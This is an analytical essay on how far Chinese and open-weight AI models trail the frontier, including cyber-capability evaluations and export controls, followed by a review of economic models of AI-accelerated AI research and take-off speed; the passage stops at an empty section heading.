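Several times in 2026, two groups reached the same result at almost the same time. In July, a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers at the University of California submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, as Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. They had used the same OpenAI model in different ways. In May, OpenAI disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Mythos could also disprove it, though by then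 the conjecture was known to be false. *AI #170* (2026), an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, notes that Mythos sometimes used a different argument.

On 26 October, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. On 23 November, both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, with Anthropic releasing first. OpenAI's proof followed about four hours later, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

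Both proofs concern the permanent, a quantity that one calculates from a square grid of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n grid grows faster than any power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds. Leaving out constants, they are:

- Anthropic: exp((log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: exp((log n)^(5/4))

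Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger. The techniques looked similar to Aaronson, but 张 reports that they differ in some key steps. OpenAI probably did not write its paper in response to Anthropic's. In September, OpenAI had needed 17 hours just to put its Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form, so four hours would have been very little time to find and formalise a different proof. More likely, it had a proof nearly ready and released it when Anthropic released its own.

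If so, the four hours reflect when the companies chose to publish more than when they made their discoveries, which could have been weeks apart. The coincidences are still good evidence that the two companies' models are close in mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that methods are spreading. Two companies with similar chips and staff and the same published research could build similar models without learning each other's secrets. Secrecy therefore does more to hold back poorer laboratories than to create gaps between the leaders.

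### Why copying doesn't smooth the frontier

Fast copying makes a lone leader less likely, but it doesn't prevent sudden jumps. Suppose five laboratories each have a model that scores 100 on some scale, and one of them finds a method that adds 30 points. That laboratory has the best model until the others copy the method, whether that takes four months or two years. In both cases, the highest score jumps by 30 points on the same day.

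Fast copying can make the change more abrupt for everyone else. The average score of the five laboratories rises by 6 points when the leader makes its discovery and by another 24 as the others catch up. Governments and customers have two years to adjust to those 24 points if copying is slow, but no more than four months if it is fast, and by then five suppliers offer the new capability instead of one.

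Copying could still make progress at the frontier more gradual indirectly. Christiano argues that a larger number of capable laboratories makes it more likely that one of them will build a slightly worse version of a breakthrough first. Cottier notes that spread also helps the leader, because no laboratory is likely to discover every useful idea itself. But GPT-3 came almost a year ahead of the trend in computation even though most laboratories still published their methods, and OpenAI had several strong rivals when it introduced reasoning models.

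As the frontier speeds up, a lag of the same number of months will leave a follower further behind in capability. Training takes months, so this will happen even if the leader's method leaks on the first day. Followers could narrow the gap by shortening their training runs or stealing the finished weights. Otherwise, a take-off that lasted only a few months could be over before they had trained a single copy.

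## How far other countries and open models trail, 2023–2026

Several groups have measured how far other countries and open models trail the best American models. Their results for mid-2026 alone range from about six weeks to eleven months, mostly because the groups measure different things.

### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure a lag by finding when the frontier first reached a trailing model's score. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind the frontier at release.

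Kimi was also about 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model on the index at the time. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. The lag in months hardly changed, because it depends only on when the frontier passed Kimi's score.

This kind of lag is backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) also estimates a forward-looking lag, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two lags are equal if the follower improves as fast as the frontier did, and the forward-looking lag is longer if the follower improves more slowly. Nobody can measure the forward-looking lag until the follower reaches that frontier.

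Lags also grow between releases. Suppose the best open model is three months behind when it comes out, and nothing better follows for three months. By then open models are six months behind. Measuring only on release days gives a lag of three months, while averaging over every day gives four and a half.

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) instead counts how many days after a proprietary model each open model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 he found a lag of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

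### China and open-weight models

Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists all of those in the table except the one for China.

| Published | Followers | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, average since January 2023 | ECI | 3 months |
| Around the end of 2025 | Chinese models, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 months |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models, average for January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
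| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. China's lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 had done so by late January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

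Chinese models were seven months behind on average and open-weight models only three, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because the best open models in the early years were American. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. Until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Chinese open models were clearly further behind than open models in general.

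Epoch AI also used a more generous rule for open-weight models, at least in its 2026 estimate. An ECI score is uncertain because it depends on which benchmark results are included, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an earlier frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, which means an open model that is probably slightly worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six, close to the Chinese figure.

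### Europe and other regions

Europe was further behind than China in the spring of 2025. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3 that May, and Epoch AI gives it 134.9 points, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored about 137 in September 2024, so Mistral trailed the frontier by nearly eight months. Its model was also 12 points below o3 and more than 4 below DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025. This is only one model, and its score could be several points off.

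The comparison also depends on which developers count as European. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI's table for the US–China comparison lists the Gemini models as both American and British. If they count as British, Britain has been at the frontier.

The United Arab Emirates was an early entrant. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. Falcon-40B scores 103.5, more than 22 points below GPT-4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a project with a different aim, in which a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its data and training code along with the weights. A project like this gives a country control over its own model, which it can value even if the model is far from the frontier.

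scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so. It also has few chips. Of all the AI computing power that companies have installed since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. All other countries together therefore have about 18%.

### Export controls and the chip gap

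The United States introduced its first export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more. China has since trailed by much less.

However, China may well be years behind in chips. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount installed worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take about two years to reach America's present level. China's models are only about half a year behind, so its developers must be making up for much of the shortage in other ways.

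The main reason is that reproducing the same ability takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. That model came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, with a score of 148.2, after training it with about an eleventh as much computation. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot used much less. Better public methods, distillation and copying could all have contributed.

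It is hard to tell how much of China's lag comes from export controls, because American companies were already ahead when the controls began, and they had more money. The lag in months hasn't grown since then, but it might have shrunk faster if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted.

The controls could matter more after a follower has trained its model. scaling01 points out that a country with a million of the newest chips can run many more copies of a model, and run them faster, than a country with older chips. Two countries with equally good models could have very different amounts of AI labour. Benchmarks don't measure this difference, which would become more important if AI were doing much of the research.

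### Kimi K3

China briefly appeared to have caught up in July 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the 16th. It was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three rivals had been out for at most 49 days.

Six days later, Chow reported from Washington that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many people there. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition between the two countries at the American Enterprise Institute, told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

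scaling01 objected to the choice of tests. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 measured vision or work as an agent. There were none for cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and no serious ones for mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Yet it was level with the best American models at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. That skill speeds up experiments in AI research, so a country can be far behind in mathematics and still have a model that is very useful for building the next one.

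The lag also changed with the index and the method. Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between the scores of two OpenAI models from February and March.

| How scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag | Months |
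|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 |
| Forecast until Moonshot matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the ECI | 8.6 |
| The same forecast from the trend for all Chinese models | 11 |

scaling01 also suspected that American companies were holding back stronger models, and named Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 as two that had presumably finished training. By October, Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Kimi K3 had been about 4.5 points behind Fable 5 in July. Three months later it was more than 13 points behind the best models. This doesn't prove that the stronger models already existed in July, but the apparent tie in Moonshot's results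 did not last.

### Why the estimates disagree

When researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026, the open ones were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too low for this reason.

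The way researchers run private tests may partly explain why Chinese models lag further behind on them than on public tests. To keep the questions secret, researchers often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and use a copy of the model run by another company. These copies sometimes have bugs that lower their scores, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

The estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. The comparison on 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. Both methods look back to when a closed model first reached the same level, so the results probably differ mainly because they use different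 tests.

None of these figures includes unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official launch. scaling01 thinks that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the real lag. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so the lag between the best internal models could be longer or shorter than the lag between released models.

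### Forecasts of catching up

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on that date. But when he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from the same company, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three months behind by Raschka's count.

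Other extrapolations disagree just as much. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, on the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task would take a person. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models about 4.4 months behind. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

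Such lines can mislead because the frontier keeps moving to new kinds of work. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". An index can show followers closing in on the tasks it contains while the leaders pull ahead on tasks not yet added.

### From months to points

A lag in months becomes a gap in ability once the frontier's speed is known:

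gap in points = frontier's gain per year × lag in years

At the ECI frontier's earlier pace of 14 points a year, China's average lag of seven months equals a gap of about 8 points (14 × 7/12). At twice that pace, the same lag equals a gap of about 16 points.

If the frontier stands at 160 when its pace doubles to 28 points a year, and the follower keeps reaching every level exactly seven months later, the gap in points doubles gradually over those seven months.

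| Months after the frontier speeds up | Frontier | Follower | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 152 | 8 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 168 | 156 | 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 176 | 160 | 16 | 7 |
| 12 | 188 | 172 | 16 | 7 |

For the first seven months, the follower is still repeating the frontier's earlier, slower progress, so the gap in ability widens steadily even though the lag in months stays the same. For the gap to stay at 8 points, the lag would have to fall to three and a half months. Newspapers might then report that the follower had halved the leader's advantage, even though it was no closer in ability.

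The same formula can show that two published figures are inconsistent. Epoch AI reported that open models were four months and 8 points behind in early 2026, which implies that the frontier was rising by 24 points a year. But Epoch AI's scores for the best models rose from 154.2 on 11 December 2025 to 159.4 on 23 April 2026, or about 14 points a year. The mismatch comes mainly from the generous rule for catching up, which shortens the lag in months but not the gap in points, which Epoch AI takes from the best estimates. With the strict lag of six months, the implied rate is 16 points a year, close to the actual rate.

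For measures that grow exponentially, such as METR's task lengths, a constant lag means a constant ratio:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With Mozilla's figures of a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time, the best closed model can do tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. When the best closed model can do tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open one can do tasks that take about seven. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about three, and the open model could do only four-hour tasks.

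### Cyber skills

The lag matters most for dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall an open-weight model and users can remove its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from July 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. Small weaknesses at each step could add up and explain the longer lag on long tasks, but AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

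Open models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the lag had narrowed, but the gap in ability may not have. The lag fell by about a third between the midpoints of the old and new ranges, and the gap in ability would have stayed the same if the frontier had improved about 45% faster. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

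In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart give its score as 160, compared with 171 for the best closed models, though some scores are based on only a few tests. An 11-point gap and a lag of six to seven months imply that the frontier was rising by about 20 points a year on this scale.

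A model this far behind can still do harm. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

The next open model to catch up in AISI's tests was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July, while open models had become more capable. Defenders still get several months' notice, but they must now prepare for more capable attackers in that time.

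## Models of AI that speeds up AI research, 2023–2025

A few months' notice would help defenders less if AI began doing the research that improves AI. Bostrom's 2014 formula divided the effort put into that research by its difficulty, but he had no measurements of either. Davidson tried to estimate both in 2023. Economists have since focused on the narrower question of whether software that improves itself would keep accelerating or slow down.

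### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In the model that Davidson built for Open Philanthropy, AI improves as developers put more effective compute into their largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Research raises the first two factors and bigger budgets raise the third. "Software quality" means only efficiency. The model converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that could do 20% of these tasks would take 10³² operations, and training AI that could do all of them would take 10³⁶. The gap is a factor of 10,000, though he thought any factor from 10 to 10⁸ was plausible.

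Davidson had only indirect evidence for the size of this gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, or about 100,000 times as much computation. A comparison with human brains gave a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger would add 120 points if the pattern held that far, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much computation. But the gap could be larger than this because AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, so it might do a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest. He chose a figure between these estimates.

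He then worked out how long developers would take to cross the gap. If AI contributed nothing to its own development, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A fuller simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raised this to twelve years. When the simulation let AI take over research tasks as it became able to do them, the time fell to about five years.

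AI can speed up research a great deal while doing only part of it. If AI automates half the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half and get through twice as much of it, so total output doubles as long as AI doubles its output on its half too. If AI can do unlimited amounts of its half, total output rises further, but the human half still limits it. Davidson guessed that the limit would be about eight times the original output. By the same reasoning, automating 20% of the tasks speeds up research by between 1.25 and 2 times, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64 times.

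His central estimate of about three years comes from 10,000 simulations with different inputs. He excluded combinations implying that AI could already do much more of the economy's work than it did in 2023, which left a narrower gap on average. In some simulations, AI also learned to do research before most other work. The median take-off lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth lasting less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5.

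### Smooth and still fast

Nothing in Davidson's model jumps. The table gives the median time that three quantities take to double as full automation of cognitive work approaches.

| Years before full automation | Software quality | Operations per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
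| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

The figures for world output are too optimistic because the model has no delay between building an AI and putting it to work. The software column matters more for forecasting. Five years before AI can do everything, someone who extrapolated the pace at that time would expect software to become about four times as efficient over those five years. Four years later, software is improving at a rate that would make it 32 times as efficient in a single year, so the forecast is badly wrong even though progress in the model is continuous.

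Davidson agreed with Christiano that take-off would probably be continuous, but not that it would probably be slow. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave about a 15% chance that a take-off with no discontinuity would last less than a year, and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five years. The fastest take-offs in his model depend heavily on increased spending. Developers used only a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training runs, so they could cross much of a narrow gap by using more of them. He expected this room for growth to shrink by 2030.

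Davidson's model assumes that capabilities improve continuously with more research, so its results are not evidence against sudden jumps. He estimated about a 6% chance of a jump equal to more than ten years of progress around human level. His own probability of a take-off in under one year was about ten percentage points higher than in the simulations, mostly because he allowed for such jumps.

Some of the inputs now look too cautious. Most measurements at the time showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson deliberately assumed 2.5 years for the algorithms that would train human-level AI. When he also ran the simulations with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median take-off shortened to 1.7 years. If human-level AI is easier to build than he thought,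 the gap between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it must be fairly small, so take-off is faster as well as earlier.

He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people chose to slow down. By the time AI reached human level, developers could run enough AI researchers to multiply the labour behind software research by more than ten. If human researchers had been doubling software quality every year, the next doubling might take about a month. Later doublings would come faster or slower depending on how quickly the research gets harder.

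### The feedback equation

Let S be the level of software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists often write the growth rate of S as

growth rate = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and k is a constant.

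For S to grow steadily, R^λ has to rise as fast as S^β. Each doubling of research effort therefore produces λ ÷ β doublings of software. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, or r.

If people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI does it, R depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with S (and absorbing the difference into k) gives

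growth rate = k × S^(λ − β)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent λ − β is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is 1, software grows exponentially. If r is less than 1, growth slows. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
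|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | equally long | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 20 years |

In the top row, software would become infinitely good after 7.7 years. Real software has limits, so r must fall below 1 before then. In the bottom row, progress fades. But the first three doublings take fairly similar times, 32 months in the top row and 42 in the bottom, so a forecaster with noisy measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

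The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is. Suppose automation increases research effort so much that the first doubling takes one month instead of twelve. All the times in the table then shrink by the same factor, and ten doublings take about 6 months in the top row and 20 months in the bottom one, compared with ten years for human researchers doubling software once a year. So even if progress slows with each doubling, take-off could be very fast if automation adds enough research effort at the start, while a loop with r just above 1 could take years to become fast.

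### Estimates of r

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one of the three excludes values below 1, at which the feedback loop would slow down.

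Across the subfields, λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. They assume that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way. With the same r but λ set to 1, β would be about 0.72 and each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. Progress would then become ten times as fast in about 23 months. The difference is not huge, but it shows that r alone does not determine the speed of an explosion.

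The data have other problems:

- Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield as its research workforce. If advances came from neighbouring fields whose workforces grew at a different rate, r is wrong.
- Computing power grew along with software over the whole period. Some gains that look like better software may have been possible only because models were getting larger, which would make r too high for a period in which the supply of chips is fixed.
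- The estimates use the efficiency of *training* a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of *running* one.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools, which could make r too low.

Davidson's 2023 model used a similar figure, with each doubling of spending on software research producing about 1.25 doublings of software quality. He called the underlying estimate of spending growth shaky. Spending buys chips as well as labour, so an r based on labour alone would be lower.

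A more basic objection is to what R measures, since the feedback equation implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits r into *efficiency*, which is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and *capability*, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

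An explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, companies spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks without gaining any AI researchers.

Tadepalli used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete to estimate capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Efficiency returns were only 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Almost half the uncertainty came from one input, the speed at which efficiency improves. An explosion never occurred when that speed was in the slowest fifth of its range, but one occurred in 85% of simulations when it was in the fastest fifth.

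Published estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months is about a third of the 13 months implied by Patel and Han's small experiments. With inputs this uncertain, I read the 49% as a sign that nobody knows whether the true value is above or below 1.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, and Houlden tried to estimate the size of a software explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their three main inputs were how much full automation would speed up software research at first, the value of r, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years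 into less than one.

These are years of total AI progress at recent rates, which came from both more computing power and better software. In the explosion, all of the progress has to come from better software.

The estimate of software's limits is the weakest of the three inputs. Davidson interviewed people about how much more efficient than a human brain AI could become, then asked others to review the answers. When a reader challenged the result, he conceded that his simulations had greatly understated the uncertainty, and that a wider range of estimates would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

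Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers a decade and includes growth in computing power. It puts the current growth of AI research effort at 25-fold a year or more, at least 600 times as fast as the growth of human research effort. It guesses that AI research effort will grow at least 12-fold a year on average without a software feedback loop, or about 100 billion times over the decade, and at least 50-fold a year with one, or 10¹⁷ times in total. These figures measure effort rather than discoveries, which will increase by a much smaller factor if ideas keep getting harder to find.

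*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, turned such assumptions into a timeline. Its multiplier is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and rises to about 5 once AI can program better than any human, then to 25 when AI matches the best human AI researchers at everything they do. It reaches 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for general superintelligence. Algorithmic progress that would take a year without AI takes about two weeks at 25 and a little more than four hours at 2,000. The scenario reaches all these stages by the end of 2027.

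The multipliers are the forecasters' judgements about future systems. They also apply only to algorithms, so total progress speeds up less. If algorithms and growing computing power each supplied half of AI progress, and only algorithms sped up 25-fold, the total would speed up 13-fold. It might speed up even less if algorithms cannot improve that quickly without more computing power for experiments.

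### Experiments need computing power

Testing ideas in AI research requires training models, so millions of AI systems doing research might soon use up all the computing power available for experiments and then have to wait. Josephson (2025) raised this objection to *AI 2027* in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted past algorithmic improvements by whether they help at every scale or only with a lot of computing power.

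Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, did little for the small models on which researchers first tried it in 2019, and became important only as models grew. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have discarded it.

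The team tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale together let the model reach the same loss with about 3.5 times less computation. Josephson used earlier research to estimate the gain from the transformer at 10 to 50 times or more in large models. He estimated that improvements which depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the gains so far. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have trouble finding the improvements that matter most.

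The 99% figure rests on narrow evidence. Nearly all the scale-dependent improvements the team found were the transformer and its descendants, so most of the total comes from a single line of invention. The team's own tests used one small model and measured only pretraining loss. They left out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

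Josephson's second example, DeepSeek's V3, is mixed evidence. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek clearly found better methods despite scarce chips, but the methods that helped it most work best in large models.

Davidson replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace even though few laboratories can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson thought this a fair point, but answered that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of the best chips, far more computing power than most researchers had a few years ago. His evidence supports the claim that large laboratories have an advantage in research. It is weaker evidence that progress would stop if their supply of chips stopped growing,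 since they already have enough for experiments of this size.

### Can labour replace computing power?

Economists state the objection in terms of the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, research output hits a ceiling however many researchers there are. The table shows how much research output rises when labour grows but computing power stays fixed, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

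| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 | 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is 0.5, multiplying labour by ten thousand speeds up research barely more than multiplying it by ten. The feedback loop then weakens, because better software supplies more AI researchers but they hardly speed up research. An explosion would be possible only if ideas got *easier* to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

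Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the laboratories responded by shifting heavily towards computing power, they must have found it easy to substitute computing power for researchers.

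They did shift heavily, and Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives a σ of 2.58. By that estimate, a software explosion is possible if r is also high enough.

Their second model treats the input as the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those models grew faster than computing power became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, probably because they could not replace it with researchers. In this model σ was estimated at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

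The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing at most companies, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using a constant ratio especially weakens the second model because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Headcounts included staff who did no research, and they estimated many wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

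Better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the second model. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run a given experiment with half the computation, but its frontier AI models also become twice as large in effective terms, and so do the experiments it needs.

### Smaller experiments and high ceilings

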